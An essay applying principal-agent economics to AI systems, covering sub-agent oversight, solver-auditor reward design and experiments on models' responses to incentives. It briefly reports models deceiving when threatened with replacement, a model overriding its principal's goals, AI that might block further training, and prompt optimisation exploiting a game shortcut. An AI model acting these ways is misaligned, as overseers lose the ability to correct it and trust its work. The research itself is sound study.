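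The worst events in Christiano's account also happen outside the delegated job. Ordinary rents might be enough to make AI systems influential, and the harm would come later from how they used that influence. Agency models measure how much the agent receives, but not what it does with the money.

Because AI systems are cheap to copy, competition between them might keep rents low, but it would not remove the rent in the one-job example. A rival that offered to work for 0.95 per good outcome would earn more from the free action than from the costly one, so the principal should turn it down. The rent would disappear if the rival's owner could pay a deposit of 0.1 in advance.

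Most agency models also assume that someone enforces the contract. Hanson's example of child monarchs can be used against his argument, because some lost their thrones, and probably their lives, to the people who governed for them. England's Edward V was twelve when his protector took the crown as Richard III. Adult rulers have also lost power to their advisers, so such cases are clearer evidence of weak institutions than of a gap in intelligence. If institutions can still punish AI systems or their owners, the ordinary models are more relevant. A reward used in training needs no court to enforce it, but it no longer constrains a system that can block further training.

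### Three ways to choose the principal and the agent

Recent papers apply the theory to narrower problems and differ on who the agent is. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) looks at systems in which one language model divides a task among others. The supervising model is the principal, and it can't see everything its sub-agents have read or how they reached their answers. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that this hidden information is harmless if all the models share a goal. They argue that the models may not share one, citing experiments in which models behaved deceptively, for example when threatened with replacement.

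In one example of incentive pay, a gold miner shirks on a fixed wage but works hard for a $100 bonus on a large find, which raises his employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money and dislikes effort. A sub-agent that omits an important fact because it no longer fits in its context window may have no such motive. In that case, a better way of passing on information would help more than a bonus. The economic model is therefore most useful for sub-agents with conflicting goals. Experiments with staged threats are limited evidence of how common such sub-agents are in ordinary use.

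*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) treats an organisation that adopts a language model as the principal. Before adoption, the organisation faces hidden characteristics in the model. It can screen candidates with its own tests and adversarial attacks, or rely on signals such as published benchmark results and model cards (documents describing a model). After adoption, it faces hidden action and can monitor the model's outputs. This is a useful checklist, but developers write the model cards and have commercial reasons to make their products look good. Spence's signalling theory therefore fits the buyer's relationship with the developer better than its relationship with the model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency economics with the common law that governs people who act for others.

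In Agarwal and colleagues' setup, the principal controls the rewards from which two models learn. One model, the solver, answers questions, and the other, the auditor, decides which answers to send for a check that uses more resources. The approach comes from Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

Suppose a bad answer brings the solver an extra 0.5, but being caught costs it 2. The auditor gets 1 for catching a bad answer, pays 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.5 if the answer was good. If a is the share of good answers and q is the share audited, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

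q = 0.5/2 = 25% and a = (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 60%.

At these values the solver does equally well with good and bad answers, and the auditor does equally well whether or not it audits. Doubling the penalty for being caught makes auditing less necessary, so the auditor halves the share of answers it audits to 12.5%, and 40% of answers are still bad. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer instead reduces the share of bad answers to 24%.

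Two learning systems may never settle at this equilibrium, however, because it is generally unstable. No fixed reward then leads to a dependable best response. Agarwal and colleagues instead use a controller that tries different sets of rewards during training and favours those that give the principal a high score. With a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, this produced 52% fewer hallucinations in coding tasks than their best baselines. On another coding benchmark, it produced 32% fewer hallucinations than a fixed reward. These results support adaptive rewards for this pair of tasks, but do not show whether larger models would respond similarly.

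The principal's score still matters. In Agarwal and colleagues' introductory example, the principal gives 0.5 to a wrong answer that the auditor catches, −1 to one that it misses and 0.1 to an honest refusal to answer. They say these values encourage refusals over made-up answers. But if the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, an answer certain to be wrong scores higher on average than a refusal.

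### Language models in delegated tasks

In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson ran an early test of language models as economic agents. They argued that a person who uses a pre-trained model cannot simply train away a conflict between its goals and hers, so her position is closer to an employer's. In a simple online shopping task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more in response to who had what information, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier alignment training.

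Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured responses to incentives more precisely. His game follows Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which members share the output but each bears the cost of their own effort. Each of two agents chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can identify the unsafe option, by making a query at a cost of k, and it can then post a warning. An agent that makes a query also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 for answering a simple question. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

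In the most controlled experiment, a script plays the partner, and the team succeeds only if the model makes the query. Success is worth 1 in total, and the model's share of this is α. A query therefore pays off for the model itself if

α > 0.35 + k.

With a cost of 0.10, for example, the model gains from a query only if its share is above 0.45, although the team gains either way. Malenfant varied the share and the cost and recorded 3,015 decisions per model. For three models, he could estimate the share above which they queried more than half the time. The table shows the average distance between this threshold and the predicted one, and how often each model queried when its private gain was −0.05, 0 or 0.05.

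| Model | Average error | Small loss | No gain or loss | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron changed their behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicts. Opus's threshold was also accurate, but it oversimplifies how Opus behaved. Opus queried in 46% of all decisions where querying meant a loss, but in only 15% of those where the loss was small. It must therefore have queried more often at some larger losses, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

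Two other models made queries more than half the time throughout. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 still responded to its share, with query rates differing by 23 percentage points between high and low shares. Anthropic's Fable 5 hardly responded, and made queries in 98% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff. Fable and Opus identified the option with the higher payoff every time Malenfant tested them on it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these choices. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. This suggests a disposition from earlier training, though a model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its behaviour.

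That disposition did not carry over to the full game, where a model plays both parts and has to relay the warnings itself. Fable queried 56% of the time when queries were free but only 6% of the time when they cost 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any of the query costs. A label such as "cooperative" would therefore be misleading even for a single model.

Sol also behaved differently in the full game. Two agents do better if both make queries than if neither does, as long as the cost is below 0.30. But above 0.15, each would do better still by answering its own question and relying on the other's warning. Sol made queries 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, so it switched near 0.30, where queries stop benefiting the pair, rather than at 0.15, where a self-interested agent would stop.

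To study instructions, Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The rewritten prompts relied on a pattern in the game: the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so Muse could succeed by choosing the second-best option without querying. When Malenfant removed this pattern, Muse's success with the same prompts fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in these two versions. Malenfant then developed CREDIT, a method that tests prompts on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no such shortcut can work. With CREDIT's prompts, Muse and Opus made the queries and used the answers in all three versions.

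Further training also changed behaviour, but not always usefully. Imitating scripted examples taught the small model Qwen3-0.6B to make costly queries, but not to take the steps that make them worthwhile. Its query rate rose from 0.4% to 75%, but it passed on useful information only 6% of the time, and its team's success rate stayed below 1%.

In these experiments, Sol and Nemotron closely followed stated incentives, while Fable's behaviour depended more on its earlier training. Rewritten instructions could override Muse's initial behaviour. However, a model that maximises the stated payoff may simply be doing what the prompt asks. In the controlled experiment, the models read a description of their payoffs and were assigned a private objective, but nobody paid them and their parameters did not change. To separate the effects of incentives and instructions, researchers could keep the payoffs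 fixed and change only whose interests the prompt tells the model to serve. To test the best response that reward design assumes, they would have to train copies of the model on different payoffs and compare their behaviour.
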